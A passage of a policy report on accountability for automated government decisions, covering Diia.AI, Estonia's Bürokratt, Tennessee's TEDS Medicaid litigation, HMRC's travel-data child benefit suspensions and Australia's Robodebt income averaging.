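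No published document seems to specify who would compensate someone who lost a loan or a flat because of a wrong certificate. The ministry, the company behind Diia, Kitsoft, Google and the keeper of the register could each have contributed to the mistake, an example of what Bovens calls the problem of many hands. Article 56 of Ukraine's constitution entitles people to compensation from the state for harm caused by unlawful acts or decisions of public bodies. Someone harmed by a wrong certificate could therefore claim against the state without first working out which program failed, but would still have to show that the state acted unlawfully and caused the loss.

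### Estonia's network of assistants

Estonia's Bürokratt is a network of connected chatbots on government agencies' own websites. It replaced earlier chatbots that, according to Apolitical, each had a fixed set of questions and answers that staff had to keep updating. Bürokratt helps people find information about services and passes them to a customer service representative when it cannot help, according to the Estonian Information System Authority, which develops it. As of June 2026, the authority's description did not mention issuing documents in the chat, which Diia.AI can do.

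Under this arrangement, a user who gets a wrong answer about tax on the tax authority's website at least knows whom to ask. The weak point is the handover between agencies. GovInsider's *Estonia eyes cross-border interoperability for Bürokratt, its ‘Siri of public services’* describes plans that include a shared knowledge base and a classifier, a program that sorts questions, to manage handovers between the assistants. If the classifier sends a question about sick pay to the wrong agency, that agency's assistant may give a correct answer that is useless to the person asking. The agency would see nothing wrong with its assistant, so someone has to be responsible for the classifier as well.

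Personal agents were due to follow from 2026, but Bürokratt's current standing is mixed. In November 2026 Estonia's Ministry of Justice and Digital Affairs rated widely used AI applications and gave Bürokratt, the state's own network, a yellow mark, according to Äripäev's *Ministeerium* (2026). The ministry advised people and organisations not to use three other applications. Silver Traat, who leads AI and innovation at the Information System Authority, responded that yellow does not mean Bürokratt is unsafe or banned. It is healthy for one part of government to grade another's system publicly, and few of the chatbots and agents in other countries have faced anything similar.

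Estonia is also preparing for agents that act on behalf of citizens. On 12 November 2026 the government approved an identity code that should link each agent to its user and show which of them carried out an action. According to *Правительство одобрило создание кода для ИИ-агентов, вызвавшее критику* (2026) in the Estonian business paper Деловые ведомости, supporters called the plan bold and critics called it a PR stunt. Such a code would help establish who did what, which is hard to do afterwards without a record, but it does not settle who should be liable for a mistake. If an agent misreads a government form and files a false declaration, a code that identifies the citizen could make her the easiest person to blame.

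### The Emirati target

The United Arab Emirates plans to adopt AI agents much faster. Its government aims to move 50% of federal sectors, services and operations to them within two years, as Ukraine's chief AI officer, Roman Kyslyi, wrote in РБК-Україна's *Епоха AI-агентів* ("The age of AI agents", 2026). Kyslyi, who promotes government agents himself, called the target extremely ambitious.

Diia.AI went from one service to four in about eight months. At that rate, putting half of Diia's 150 services into the chat would take roughly another 16 years, though later services should be quicker to add because the platform and the gateway already exist. But an agent could deal with half of all requests by handling fewer than 20 popular services. In the Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine's *Our goal is to launch AI in the Diia app* (2025), Dmytro Ovcharenko, technical director of the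 ministry's AI centre, says that 20 services account for 70% of requests.

A firm deadline can stop agencies from running pilots for years without changing anything that citizens notice, but a percentage target rewards the number of services moved rather than the quality of the decisions. The e-Governance Academy warned its European regions that automating eligibility decisions before establishing who is accountable for them makes existing problems worse. That warning applies even more strongly to a whole government with a deadline. A ministry that is short of its quota near the deadline has a reason to let agents issue refusals and penalties as well as certificates. The Emirati government could reduce that pressure by counting certificates and other copies of records separately from decisions about people, and by requiring a published error rate and a working appeal process before any service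 that makes such decisions counts towards the 50%.

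## Medicaid eligibility systems that many US states buy from one contractor

Software in many American states decides who keeps Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for Americans with low incomes and for many disabled people. States run Medicaid under federal rules and share the cost with the federal government, which pays about two thirds in Tennessee. The states' eligibility systems are mostly fixed-rule software, with no language model involved.

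The consulting firm Deloitte dominates this market. *A Deloitte-Run System Denied Medicaid Benefits for Michigan’s Disabled* (Pradhan, Liss and Wells, 2026) reports that at least 25 states have hired it to build or run systems that control access to Medicaid and other benefits. Tennessee's system has the fullest public record because 35 children and adults sued the state in 2020, in the class action *A.M.C. v. Smith*. The 116-page *Memorandum Opinion* (2024) from the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Tennessee describes how the software worked and how it failed.

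### Renewal without a caseworker

Tennessee's Medicaid programme, TennCare, covers about 1.7 million people. Its eligibility system, TEDS, went live statewide in May 2019, replacing two older systems that could not decide a case by themselves. TEDS can approve an application or renewal overnight without anyone looking at it.

Most enrollees come up for renewal once a year. TEDS first checks the data the state already holds or can get from other sources, such as the Social Security Administration (SSA). If the data show the person still qualifies in any category, the system renews her coverage. Otherwise she receives a partly completed form, and the state may then ask for proof of her income or savings. If she does not reply, or if the system finds that she no longer qualifies, it produces a notice with the date her coverage will end. A birthday, a new job or a change in her household can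 trigger a similar check between renewals. Before the pandemic the state processed about 100,000 renewals and 200,000 of these extra checks a month.

When the records are right, automatic renewal means people don't have to fill out a form or risk losing their insurance over paperwork. Judge Waverly Crenshaw accepted that TEDS works as intended for hundreds of thousands of people, but the lawsuit was about those whose records were wrong or incomplete.

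### Wrong categories and wrong households

Tennessee has more than 40 categories of Medicaid eligibility. Three of them protect people who used to receive SSI, the benefit for disabled and older people with little money. One is for "disabled adult children", who became disabled before age 22 and lost SSI, typically because they began receiving Social Security through a parent who had retired or died. Another, known as Pickle after the amendment that created it, is for people who would still qualify for SSI if the state ignored later cost-of-living rises in their Social Security. The third is for certain disabled widows and widowers.

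The category matters because the state counts income differently for each one. Suppose a disabled man receives $1,300 a month in Social Security through his late father, including $300 from cost-of-living increases since he lost SSI. The income limit is $914, as in a 2023 Tennessee notice. The Pickle rule excludes the $300, so the state counts $1,000 and he is over the limit. But he qualifies under the rule for disabled adult children, because the state then counts none of the $1,300.

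Michael Hill lost his coverage through a mistake of this kind. When the state moved his records into TEDS in January 2019, the conversion put him in the Pickle category instead of the one for disabled adult children. TEDS may well have done the arithmetic correctly, but it applied the Pickle rule, found his income too high and started to end his insurance.

For other people, TEDS lacked the data that would have triggered a check of whether they qualified under a particular category. For several months after the launch, it did not consistently load the data needed to assess former SSI recipients. The state did not properly load the markers for disabled adult children and widowed people until April 2023. TEDS also failed to identify some people who were still receiving SSI, which automatically qualifies them for TennCare. One of them, Carlissa Caudill, who has advanced lung disease, went two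 months without insurance in 2019 and avoided treatment because she could not afford it.

The move to TEDS also put some enrollees in the wrong household. DiJuana Davis's family had the same case number in the old system as another family, so the state merged the two. TEDS sent her letters to the wrong address, received no reply and ended coverage for Davis and her five children in August 2019. She had to miss an operation that TennCare had already approved, and by the time the state restored her coverage she was pregnant and could not have it. She had serious complications that the operation would have prevented. TennCare had no way to identify the other people it had put in the wrong household and relied on them to appeal or apply again.

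Staff could have caught some of these errors. When a marker was missing from its usual place, they were supposed to search the underlying data for it, but did not do so consistently. In 2023 an employee missed the marker for Patrick Guyton, a disabled man. His mother then wrote on a state questionnaire that he belonged to a programme for people with intellectual disabilities, and faxed documents to prove it. TennCare still sent a notice ending his cover, and admitted the mistake only after she appealed.

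### What the notices left out

TEDS assembles its notices from a template and if-then rules that insert standard sentences. Every notice included a sentence saying that TennCare had looked at the recipient "for different kinds of coverage" before deciding, even when the system lacked the data to check the disability categories. Hill's sister believed this and assumed the state had considered the right category for him. Crenshaw found such assurances untrue and misleading.

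Until December 2022 the notices also cited a 95-page set of regulations instead of the rule behind the decision. More than 179,000 people received such a notice. Kimberly Hagan, the TennCare official with the final say over TEDS, admitted that federal law required a specific citation. The state had put off adding one for over three years because it considered other work on the system more urgent.

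The notices omitted two ways to regain coverage. Someone who lost her insurance for not returning a form could still send it within 90 days and, if she qualified, have her coverage restored from the date it ended. The state could also accept a late appeal if she had a good reason for the delay. Officials said they left these options out because people who knew about them might put off replying, but offered no credible evidence for this.

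### Why appeals missed so many errors

Between March 2019 and October 2022, TennCare received 88,604 on-time appeals from people facing the loss or review of their cover. It resolved 74,629 of them, or 84%, in the person's favour without a hearing. The state could fairly present this as a sign that appeals worked, but it also means that TennCare reversed tens of thousands of decisions on review, although some of these people may only have sent in a missing document. The figures exclude anyone who appealed late or not at all.

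When people said they had appealed late because a notice never arrived, TennCare, Tennessee's Medicaid program, did not accept that reason unless its own records supported them or they could explain further. A family whose address the state had recorded wrongly could therefore lose its coverage and then miss the deadline to appeal.

The notices did not list the facts the state had relied on, yet people who appealed had to identify a mistake in those facts. Lawyers at TennCare screened appeals for a "valid factual dispute", meaning a claim that would change the outcome if true. Grusin and Edwards (2024), who work for the National Health Law Program, which represented the plaintiffs, describe this in *Case Explainer* as having to prove in advance that one would win. This overstates the written rule, which required only a claim, but the screening was still strict in practice. Samantha Turner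 told the call centre that her children must be eligible because she, her husband and their baby were. She was right, and a defect in TEDS had caused the refusals, but TennCare closed both children's appeals without a hearing.

5,767 timely appeals ended without a hearing, a decision for the enrollee or a withdrawal. Another 6,706 went to a hearing, almost half of them after more than 90 days. About 70% of appeals came in by phone, and TennCare did not send callers a copy of what the call handler wrote down for them.

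The call centre could also steer people away from appealing. A contractor, Automated Health Systems, runs it with about 400 workers, who cannot decide whether someone is eligible. As with the American Social Security line, callers could reach a person who had no power to correct the decision. When Davis rang, a worker told her that all she could do was apply again, which was untrue. A new application went back through the same software. Caudill applied twice in September 2019, and TennCare wrongly refused her both times.

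Lawyers got much faster results. On 10 October 2019, the Tennessee Justice Center wrote to TennCare about Johnny Walker, another SSI recipient, and the state restored his cover the next day. Turner's son Jackson had been uninsured for 19 months when the centre contacted TennCare's general counsel about him, and the state approved him a day later. Officials evidently had the information and power to correct these cases quickly once someone senior looked at them.

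Individual appeals led to one wider correction. In 2020, after cases such as Caudill's and Walker's, TennCare began asking the SSA to confirm that a person had stopped receiving SSI before acting on that information. It did not add questions about past SSI to its own forms until September 2023, more than four years after the launch.

### The ruling and the missing remedy

The court had agreed to decide 15 central questions for everyone affected. In his detailed analysis, Crenshaw ruled at least partly for the plaintiffs on nine of them. A summary near the start of the opinion lists a tenth win for them, on whether notices must explain why a person is ineligible in every category, but Crenshaw rejected that claim in the analysis.

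- Under the Due Process Clause of the US Constitution, which requires fair procedures before the state takes away a benefit, the judge found against the notices' general citation and their silence about late appeals and the 90-day period. He also rejected the screening of appeals and the refusal to excuse people who said they had received no notice.
- Under the Medicaid Act, he found that the general citation and the screening were unlawful.
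- Under the Americans with Disabilities Act, he found that the state had discriminated by leaving disabled people dependent on a system that it knew could not reliably consider their categories.

The state argued that TEDS was designed to consider every category and that its failures came from bad data, staff mistakes or other defects. That may describe the software accurately, but Crenshaw held that it made no legal difference, writing that "TennCare cannot divorce itself from TEDS or its workers." In Bovens's terms, the court held the organisation responsible as a body.

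The plaintiffs lost their claim about the help TennCare gives disabled people with renewals. The official who decides on requests for adjustments had worked almost alone for years and had granted none related to renewals since at least 2020. But the judge had to decide only whether arrangements for this help existed, and he concluded that they did, perhaps "in name only". StateScoop's *Automated Medicaid system contributed to thousands losing health care coverage* wrongly reported this part of the ruling as a finding against the state.

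The plaintiffs' stories show in detail how errors happened, but not how common they were, because lawyers had selected the cases. Judge Crenshaw excluded the plaintiffs' expert witness partly because the expert had not taken a random sample of files and, Crenshaw thought, had relied on material chosen by the plaintiffs.

The plaintiffs, who did not ask for damages, wanted the state to restore coverage to everyone in the class who was still without it, and keep it in place until the state had properly checked each person's eligibility. In a brief filed before the ruling, TennCare (2024) objected that this would mean reinstating hundreds of thousands of people, none of whom had testified. Many of them had presumably become ineligible. But this is far more people than filed timely appeals, which suggests that most people who lost coverage never appealed in time.

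Crenshaw ordered mediation instead of imposing a remedy at once. The two sides had 30 days to choose a mediator and up to four months to agree on a plan, according to the National Center for Law and Economic Justice's *Federal court*. If they failed, the court would hold a hearing on what the state must do, according to the Tennessee Justice Center's *A.M.C. v. Smith, Middle District of Tennessee*. In September 2024 the judge confirmed in an *Agreed Order Granting Motion to Alter or Amend the Judgment* (2024) that his ruling was not final and that the time to appeal had not begun. As of early December 2026, there seems to be no public record of a settlement, a final judgment or an appeal. The plaintiffs have established that the state broke the law, but it is unclear whether anyone outside the named group has regained coverage because of the case.

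### Michigan's disabled applicants

Deloitte has run Michigan's Medicaid eligibility system since 2006 under contracts worth about $768 million. Pradhan and colleagues found that the system had misdirected people with disabilities. This mistake can do as much harm as a wrong income figure. For example, if the software tests a disabled woman only against the limits for other adults, it may deny her coverage even though she qualifies through a disability category.

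Marie Noon, a former bank manager, has a rare form of inflammatory arthritis and takes eight medications a day. She had gone back to work after eight years of being unable to. In 2025 she lost her private insurance and applied for Medicaid. Michigan denied her application, although she was eligible, and she paid hundreds of dollars for medicine herself. The state reversed its decision after months of pressure, according to the public radio version of the story, *Deloitte-run systems denied Medicaid to disabled people* (2026). Noon is comfortable with technology and had a lawyer, but she still wanted to give up several times.

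The lawyer blamed an IT error, which is plausible. But no court has examined Michigan's system as Crenshaw examined Tennessee's, so the evidence about what went wrong inside it is weaker.

### Who is responsible and who pays

In Tennessee, four organisations shared the work that led to a decision:

| Organisation | Its part | Who has questioned it |
|---|---|---|
| TennCare | Makes the final choices on TEDS's design and updates, and is legally responsible for decisions | A federal court, which found its director liable |
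| Deloitte | Designed and built TEDS, maintains and updates it | US senators, by letter |
| Automated Health Systems | Answers calls, takes applications and appeals | TennCare, which imposed a correction plan in 2022 |
| Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency | Pays most of the programme's costs, guided TEDS's design, can relax deadlines | Congress can, but the court case did not |

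A wrong refusal might result from a rule the state misunderstood, a rule Deloitte coded badly or a record that arrived incomplete. The court did not have to distinguish between these causes, because the state is responsible for all of them. This helps enrollees, who cannot see the contract and would otherwise have to prove which organisation was at fault. But Deloitte was not a defendant, so the ruling does not establish how much of the failure was Deloitte's.

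During the backlog that followed the pandemic, CMS temporarily waived the 90-day deadline for deciding appeals, on condition that people kept their coverage while they waited. Because of the waiver, Crenshaw ruled for the state on late hearings.

When a system fails, enrollees bear the consequences first. One Tennessee mother paid $200 for her baby's vaccinations and owed his doctor more than $2,600 because TEDS had recorded the wrong start date for the baby's coverage. The state eventually backdated the coverage. Backdating can cover old bills but cannot make up for treatment that an enrollee missed.

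States then pay to correct the software and defend it in court. Failures during post-pandemic renewals cost them millions in contractor and legal fees, according to Stanford Health Policy's *AI Could Ease Looming Medicaid Work-Requirement Rollout* (2026). The federal government can pay up to 90% of the cost of building an approved eligibility system and 75% of the cost of running one, so some of this money may be federal. A contractor that charges for correcting its own mistakes has less reason to avoid them. A state could require its contractor to correct coding errors for free and pay it only for software changes required by new policy, provided that both sides record which work is which.

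In October 2025, Democratic senators Ron Wyden, Elizabeth Warren and Raphael Warnock and independent senator Bernie Sanders opened an inquiry into the contractors Deloitte, GDIT, Gainwell Technologies and Conduent. *Senators Press Deloitte, Other Contractors on Errors in Medicaid Eligibility Systems* (Pradhan and Liss, 2025) reports that the senators questioned the companies about faulty technology and the risk that new work requirements would cause more people to lose coverage. They wrote that each company had a duty to build a working system instead of putting its profits first. Wyden also said that the companies "profit when Americans don't get health care". The size of the contracts shows that the companies earn a great deal from these systems, but not that they earn more when someone loses coverage. Because the senators were in the minority, they could not compel the companies to answer.

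### Do the same faults recur across states?

The inquiry followed a KFF Health News investigation that reported widespread problems in states with Deloitte-run systems. Tennessee and Michigan both turned away disabled people who qualified, though the causes may differ.

Tennessee merged Davis's household with another because two families had the same number in an old state database. This would happen elsewhere only if another state's records had a similar fault. Errors affecting former SSI recipients are more likely to recur across states, because federal law requires states to cover these groups and states get the data from the same federal agency. Any contractor could find those rules hard to code. No published evidence shows that the same Deloitte code caused errors in several states.

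Deloitte's market share can also make its systems seem more prone to failure than other contractors' systems, even if they aren't. If every contractor's systems failed equally often, about half of the states with failures would still be Deloitte customers. Testing whether Deloitte does worse would require comparing error rates in its states with those in other states, adjusting for differences in their rules and the age of their data.

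CMS is well placed to look for faults that state systems share. It could write a set of fictional cases, such as a disabled adult child with $1,300 a month from a parent's Social Security, and have every state run them through its system. It could also require a contractor that finds a defect in one state to check its other customers' systems and report the result. Neither step would need a lawsuit, and both would work whether the cause was shared code or a federal rule that several companies had misread.

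### Work requirements and the case for AI

The systems will soon have to handle much more work. Under President Trump's 2025 tax and spending law, about 18.5 million adults on Medicaid in 42 states and the District of Columbia could have to show that they work, study or do community service, or that they are exempt. States must begin enforcing this by January 2027, but CMS did not issue the detailed rules until 1 June 2026. *Trump's Medicaid Work Rules Force States To Scrap Plans and Rework Systems* (Pradhan and Liss, 2026) reports that advisers to the states said the rules would force states to scrap months of preparation.

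States will also have to check eligibility at least twice a year, which for 18.5 million people means at least 37 million checks. Even a low error rate would produce far more cases than lawyers could take on one at a time. If a hypothetical 1% of those checks wrongly ended someone's coverage, there would be 370,000 wrongful decisions a year.

Six state agencies have committed to using AI tools for this work and 21 more are considering it. Health law professor Michelle Mello and doctoral student Himaja Nagireddy, whose article Stanford Health Policy summarises, argue that AI could help if states limit it to suitable tasks, such as checking a county's unemployment rate against a reliable table. Language models can also find a specific fact in a scanned payslip or a doctor's handwritten notes and refer uncertain cases to staff. Someone too ill to work could then prove her exemption with papers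 she already has, instead of finding the right box on a form.

Deciding whether someone is "medically frail", one of the grounds for exemption, is riskier because it requires judging whether a serious condition significantly limits their ability to work or volunteer. The doctor's notes that a model reads may have been written for treatment and not mention work. A state that uses a predictive tool also has to decide how much evidence to require. If it demands strong evidence, sick people will lose their insurance, but if it accepts weak evidence, it may face federal action for keeping ineligible people enrolled.

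Competition among suppliers could improve the tools, but 30 states plan to keep their existing suppliers, citing time pressure, cost and untested products. Sixteen of those states use a company whose earlier eligibility software led to complaints to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. Keeping a known supplier is understandable when time is so short, because moving records to a new system is risky, as Tennessee found.

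The Tennessee cases partly support the argument for AI. Caudill wrote in the margin of a form that she had advanced lung disease, and Guyton's mother wrote the name of his programme on another. A language model could have flagged both notes so a caseworker could look for a missing category. But TennCare had already received Guyton's evidence, and its staff had failed to act on it. A state could use AI to confirm straightforward exemptions but require that, before anyone loses cover, a caseworker who can change the decision reads the whole file. This would take more staff time and keep some ineligible people insured for longer, but a mistake by the AI would be much less likely to leave a sick person without treatment.

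## British child benefit payments stopped on the basis of border records

Tennessee's software made mistakes partly because the state's own records were incomplete or mixed up. HMRC, Britain's tax authority, relied on another department's records when it stopped child benefit for about 23,800 families in 2025. Travel data from the Home office, the interior ministry, appeared to show the families leaving the country without coming back. HMRC's chief executive, John-Paul Marks (2026), later told Parliament that about 14,400 of them were eligible. One parent, Eve Craven, lost her payments after five days in New York with her son, according to the BBC's *HMRC to review suspending 23,500 child benefit payments*.

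HMRC compared two sets of records about the same people, a method called data matching, and did not use a language model. But an AI agent that looked up the same travel records would encounter the same gaps.

Child benefit goes to around 6.9 million families and in 2026–27 pays £27.05 a week for the first child and £17.90 for each further one. Claimants generally have to live in the UK, and entitlement normally ends after eight weeks abroad. But a parent who claims for a newborn may not hear from HMRC again until the child is 16, so a family that emigrates without reporting it can keep receiving payments for years. HMRC originally estimated that it lost between £10 million and £30 million a year this way.

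### From a flight to a stopped payment

The National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) reports that HMRC sent the Home Office each claimant's name, address, date of birth and National Insurance number. The Home Office compared these with passenger details that airlines must submit before a journey, and returned a list of claimants who seemed to have been abroad for at least 12 weeks. HMRC removed some people from the list, such as government employees posted overseas. It then opened an enquiry into each remaining case, suspended the payments immediately and wrote to ask for evidence that the family lived in the UK. If nobody replied within a month, HMRC ended the claim.

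Airlines send passenger lists in advance so that border officials can check people before they arrive, but the lists do not confirm that anyone boarded. Britain does not collect border control data on people leaving, and the Home Office's data-sharing systems do not hold its records of people entering. An "absence" was therefore inferred from a listed flight out with no listed flight back.

### What a missing return can mean

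A family that never travelled leaves the same pattern in the data as one that emigrates. Sharna Vincent and her family had booked a trip to Portugal in October 2023 but cancelled it because of a serious illness, according to The Detail's *Calls for inquiry as faulty Home Office data leaves thousands*. HMRC wrote to her about the trip two years later.

A family that flew out and came home by ferry or through the Channel Tunnel also had no recorded return, because HMRC's first checks used only flight data. Other records were wrong or attached to the wrong person. The Detail's *HMRC ‘urgently reviewing’ flawed benefit crackdown as families impacted across the UK* reported that Simon Pilbrow flew from Heathrow to Vienna and back for a five-day holiday in 2023, but HMRC told him it had no record of his return. It is unclear what went wrong in his case.

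Travel through Ireland also produced false signals, because British and Irish citizens can move freely between the two countries and there are no routine passport checks at the land border. A family might fly from Belfast to Spain, fly back to Dublin and drive home. The British data would include the flight out, but not the flight into Dublin or the drive across the border. Marks reported that 744, or 90%, of the 826 Northern Ireland families HMRC investigated were eligible.

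HMRC did not notice this in its 2024 pilot. The HMRC official Jonathan Athow told the Treasury Committee in January 2026 that the pilot had probably included only about 140 cases from Northern Ireland, which may have been too few to reveal the problem (*Oral evidence*, 2026). But 140 cases should have been enough if they resembled the later ones. Across the whole pilot, 46% of the matches HMRC investigated were false alarms. In a group of 140, chance would typically move that share by up to eight percentage points, so anyone who looked at Northern Ireland separately would have noticed a figure near 90%.

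### What the pilot had shown

The pilot covered a random sample of 200,000 claimants. HMRC opened 3,656 enquiries and found 61% of those claims ineligible, compared with 50% in its other child benefit checks. The auditors report that the pilot prevented an estimated £15 million in incorrect payments, while ministers told Parliament the figure was £17 million. HMRC calculated that a full programme would save £14 for every £1 spent, compared with the government's usual minimum of £3.

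The same results contained a warning. HMRC had stopped payments to 1,411 families who were eligible, 39% of those it investigated. It had also cleared 527 matched claimants before opening an enquiry, which brings the false matches to 1,938. As a share of everyone in the sample whom HMRC did not find ineligible, that is:

1,938 / (200,000 − 2,245) ≈ 0.98%

The matching therefore wrongly flagged about one in 100 of these families. HMRC found about 1.1% of the sample ineligible, so false matches were almost as common as true ones. If the same false-match rate applied to all 6.9 million families, the matching would wrongly flag about 68,000 of them.

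HMRC knew that it would investigate some eligible families. Its equality assessment called the effect on them a "small additional administrational burden", and HMRC thought this better than asking every claimant to reconfirm their eligibility regularly. That comparison is reasonable if families only have to answer a letter, but it leaves out the harm of losing the payments while HMRC considers the reply.

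### The employment check that HMRC left out

In the pilot, experienced staff looked up each matched claimant in the Pay As You Earn (PAYE) system, through which employers report wages and deduct tax. If someone was still working in the UK during or after the supposed absence, HMRC usually left the claim alone. This check cleared the 527 claimants in advance, but it could not help self-employed people, whom PAYE does not cover.

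HMRC had planned to use experienced tax credits staff for the wider rollout, which began in August 2025, but they were not available in time and it used temporary staff instead. It decided that checking PAYE records was too complicated for them, and staff agreed at a workshop in May to move the check to the end of the process, after payments had stopped. As a result, HMRC was asking some parents to prove that they lived in Britain while its own PAYE system showed that they worked there. The Treasury's *Child Benefit* (2025), a minister's written answer to Parliament, said only that HMRC had left out the check to "streamline the process".

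The Home Office also matched records going back five years in the rollout, instead of 12 months as in the pilot. HMRC had not planned this and noticed only after the rollout had begun. Families received questions about old holidays, and some of the supposed absences ended before the child was born.

When HMRC ran a simpler version of the employment check in October and November 2025, it automatically restored 5,327 payments, about 37% of those to families who proved eligible. Most of the others would probably have lost their payments even if HMRC had kept the check. Meg Hillier, who chairs the Treasury Committee, called dropping the check a "costly error", according to the BBC's *HMRC's suspension of child benefit payments 'cavalier'*. She was right, but HMRC did more of the damage by stopping payments before asking any questions.

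HMRC told the auditors that its staff, not software, decided to suspend each payment. This was a form of review before suspension, but staff opened 5,240 enquiries in the week of 20 October alone, and without the employment records they had little evidence for questioning a match.

### What families had to prove

HMRC asked families for four kinds of evidence within a month: return tickets, bank statements, a letter from the child's school and a patient summary from their doctor. People who had travelled to the European Economic Area, which includes the EU, received a 14-page form with 73 questions. HMRC believes these travellers were the majority but could not say how many there were. It had not tested the form or consulted its own customer service specialists.

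This shifted the burden of proof to the claimant, as Australia's Robodebt scheme had done. Vincent could not produce a return ticket because she had not made the journey. In late October, HMRC began to let people confirm over the phone that they lived in the UK, without sending documents.

### How many were eligible, and what HMRC saved

HMRC repeatedly changed the figures it gave Parliament. It first reported 3,673 eligible families to the end of October 2025. In January 2026 Marks told the committee that the number was 17,048 and that HMRC had so far confirmed only 5% of claims as ineligible, though he expected that share to reach 30% to 50%. By March HMRC had revised the totals to 13,700 eligible and 9,600 ineligible. It had mistakenly included cases that staff had assessed but never opened as enquiries, according to Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC on update on Child Benefit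 compliance exercise* (2026). As of 27 July the totals were 14,400 eligible and 9,300 ineligible, with about 100 cases open.

Some of the 14,400 may not have been eligible, because HMRC accepted their word over the phone. The count of ineligible families may also include some who lived in Britain. It rose from 1,000 at the end of December to 9,600 at the end of February, and Marks had said in January that people with open cases had not responded to letters or calls. Most of the ineligible group were probably people who never replied. Some may well have ignored the letters because they had emigrated, but others may have moved house or given up.

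HMRC estimates that the first rollout saved £60 million, or about £6,450 for each ineligible family. A family with two children receives about £2,340 a year at current rates, so the estimate appears to count nearly three years of payments for a family of that size. HMRC originally assumed savings of £128 million in the first year. In September 2026 Marks said that the five-year total would fall short of the £350 million forecast in 2024. HMRC had not yet worked out the cost of correcting the mistakes.

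By April 2026 HMRC had paid £3,200 in compensation to 51 people, about £63 each. HMRC pointed to this low total when auditors asked about claimants' experience. But families had to ask for compensation and show financial loss or distress, so the total is a poor measure of how many lost money or were distressed.

### Who accepted responsibility

Marks apologised in a November 2025 letter to the Treasury Committee, quoted in Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC to the Chair of Treasury Committee* (2025). In January he told the committee that moving the employment check had been the wrong judgement. He answered to Parliament for the change, but it was harder to establish who should have stopped it. An internal audit found that HMRC had not put any single senior official in charge of the programme and staff had made important decisions without enough scrutiny.

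No one outside HMRC was responsible for examining its decision to remove the check. The Home Office had warned that its data alone could not establish residence. A board led by the Cabinet Office and the Treasury had recommended the wider rollout after seeing the pilot's results, but its remit covered data sharing, not what HMRC did with the data afterwards. HMRC did not tell the board that it was removing the check, and the post-pilot rules did not require it to. The board therefore backed the rollout on evidence from a process that HMRC was about to change. It now asks departments every year to declare such changes.

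HMRC's performance figures also did little to reveal the problem, because they measured how many ineligible claims it found. The clearest sign was the rise in calls from claimants, from 132 in the week of 15 September to 2,798 in the week of 20 October. By then, reporters and MPs were also raising the problem. HMRC changed the process within two to four weeks, much faster than New York dealt with its chatbot. The Public Accounts Committee's *HMRC’s anti-fraud intervention on child benefit* (2026) announced a further inquiry, with evidence due by 3 July.

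### The second rollout

HMRC stopped opening enquiries at the end of October 2025 and started again in March 2026 with a different process:

| | Pilot, 2024 | First rollout, 2025 | Second rollout, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel data | Flights | Flights | Flights, ferries and Channel Tunnel trains |
| Employment check | Before the enquiry | After payments stopped | Before the enquiry |
| Payments suspended | Immediately | Immediately | After a month without a reply |
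| Evidence requested | Varied documents | Four kinds | Bank statements and travel documents |
| Enquiries opened | 3,656 | 23,794 | Almost 4,100 by 27 July |
| Found ineligible | 61% | 39% | Almost half of about 650 closed cases |

The percentages are not directly comparable because the first rollout includes families that the pilot's employment check would have cleared in advance. The National Audit Office puts the share of ineligible matches, on a comparable basis, at 54% in the pilot and 38% in the first rollout.

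HMRC also now excludes people in Northern Ireland who travel to Ireland. More than half of the families in the closed cases were still eligible, so the matching is still a poor way to tell who has emigrated. But a family that replies in time continues to receive payments while HMRC investigates, which makes a false match far less harmful.

### When an agent reads the same record

The DWP, which runs most other British benefits, is considering using the travel data too. An AI agent handling a benefit claim could retrieve an entry such as "absent for 12 weeks" in seconds. Unless the Home Office attached an explanation, the entry would not show that it came from airline lists and excluded returns through Dublin. The department supplying such a record should therefore state what it covers, and the agency using it should treat it only as a reason to investigate further.

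An agent might have helped HMRC by searching the employment records that the temporary staff found too complicated and passing uncertain cases to experienced staff. Those cases would have included company directors and people with international employers, whose British pay does not prove that they live in Britain.

HMRC can restore a payment, but the record that caused the mistake belongs to the Home Office and has to be corrected separately. In November 2026 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, reprimanded the Home Office over Helios, a different border system used for watch lists. According to the ICO's *Home Office reprimanded after personal information failings at UK border* (2026), Helios users could not correct mistakes themselves and had no dedicated way to report them to the owner of the source data. The Home Office had also told staff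 to leave personal information out of their reports, which made it virtually impossible to identify the record that needed correcting.

The ICO does not seem to have published a ruling on the child benefit case. HMRC is considering searching further back in the travel data and plans to take steps to avoid investigating the same people again for the same reason. The DWP could still wrongly investigate a family that HMRC had already cleared, unless HMRC passed on what it had learned or the Home Office corrected the record.

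## Australia's Robodebt and the automated benefit cancellations that followed

Robodebt was an automated Australian scheme that compared tax records with the earnings people had reported while on benefits, and demanded repayment of supposed overpayments. The software used simple arithmetic, not a language model. Between 2015 and 2019 the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, according to Beach (2026) in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, the Federal Court judgment that approved compensation for them. The government kept the scheme running for almost three years after the press had reported many examples of its mistakes, whereas HMRC changed its child benefit checks within weeks of the first wave of complaints.

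The departments responsible were the Department of Human Services, which ran the benefits agency Centrelink and built the scheme, and the Department of Social Services, which was in charge of benefits policy. The fullest account of their actions comes from a Royal Commission, a public inquiry led by Catherine Holmes, which reported in July 2023. Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints the Commission's overview.

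### How averaging creates a debt

Australian law bases a benefit on what a person actually earns in each fortnight, so that someone who loses work gets help when they need it. The tax office instead holds the total an employer paid the person over a longer period, often a whole financial year. Robodebt's software divided this total evenly among the fortnights in the period and treated the result as the person's income in each one, a method officials called income averaging.

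Suppose a simplified benefit pays A$500 a fortnight, reduced by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100. A warehouse worker earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and receives the benefit for 13 fortnights, in which she earns nothing. She reports this correctly, receives A$6,500 in total and owes nothing. But her employer has told the tax office only that it paid her A$26,000 that year. Spread over 26 fortnights, that makes A$1,000 in each, including the 13 without any earnings:

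entitlement per fortnight = 500 − 0.5 × (1,000 − 100) = A$50

debt = 13 × (500 − 50) = A$5,850

The software would calculate that she should have received A$650 instead of A$6,500. With the 10% penalty that the scheme could add, the government would demand A$6,435.

Employers did not have to state the exact dates of a job, but if hers had, the software could have spread the A$26,000 over the 13 fortnights she worked and found no debt.

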